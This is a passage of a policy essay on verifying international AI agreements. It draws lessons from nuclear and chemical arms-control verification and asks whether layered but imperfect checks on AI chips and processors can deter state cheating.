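These are common causes of failure, but they differ from the most worrying ones in AI verification. The CTBTO can see when a station stops sending data or a government stops paying, and stations in other countries keep recording. A missing batch of chips or a flaw in a trusted processor might go unnoticed. An international AI verifier would probably face the political problems too, because it would need money, host governments and a treaty in force.

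### Could imperfect checks still deter?

Checks can make cheating risky even if they aren't fully independent. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who told senators considering the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He argued that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were good enough. A government planning a violation may not know which AI checks share a weakness, or whether a foreign agency has a source inside the project.

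This is a good argument for using several imperfect checks, but a weakness they share could make cheating more attractive. A government that learned of a flaw in a widely used chip might reasonably expect several checks to miss its violation. The missile treaty was also easier to verify, since it banned whole classes of large physical objects and gave inspectors access to specified sites.

Other governments also have to respond to what verifiers find. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites Iran, where nuclear inspections could identify non-compliance but the consequences took decades. An AI developer might gain a lasting advantage in much less time.

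How much certainty states demand will depend on how much harm they think a hidden violation could do. Harack and colleagues note that states took decades to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention because they wanted to solve the verification problem first. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no formal verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that expect AI to decide future wars will probably worry more about secret violations.
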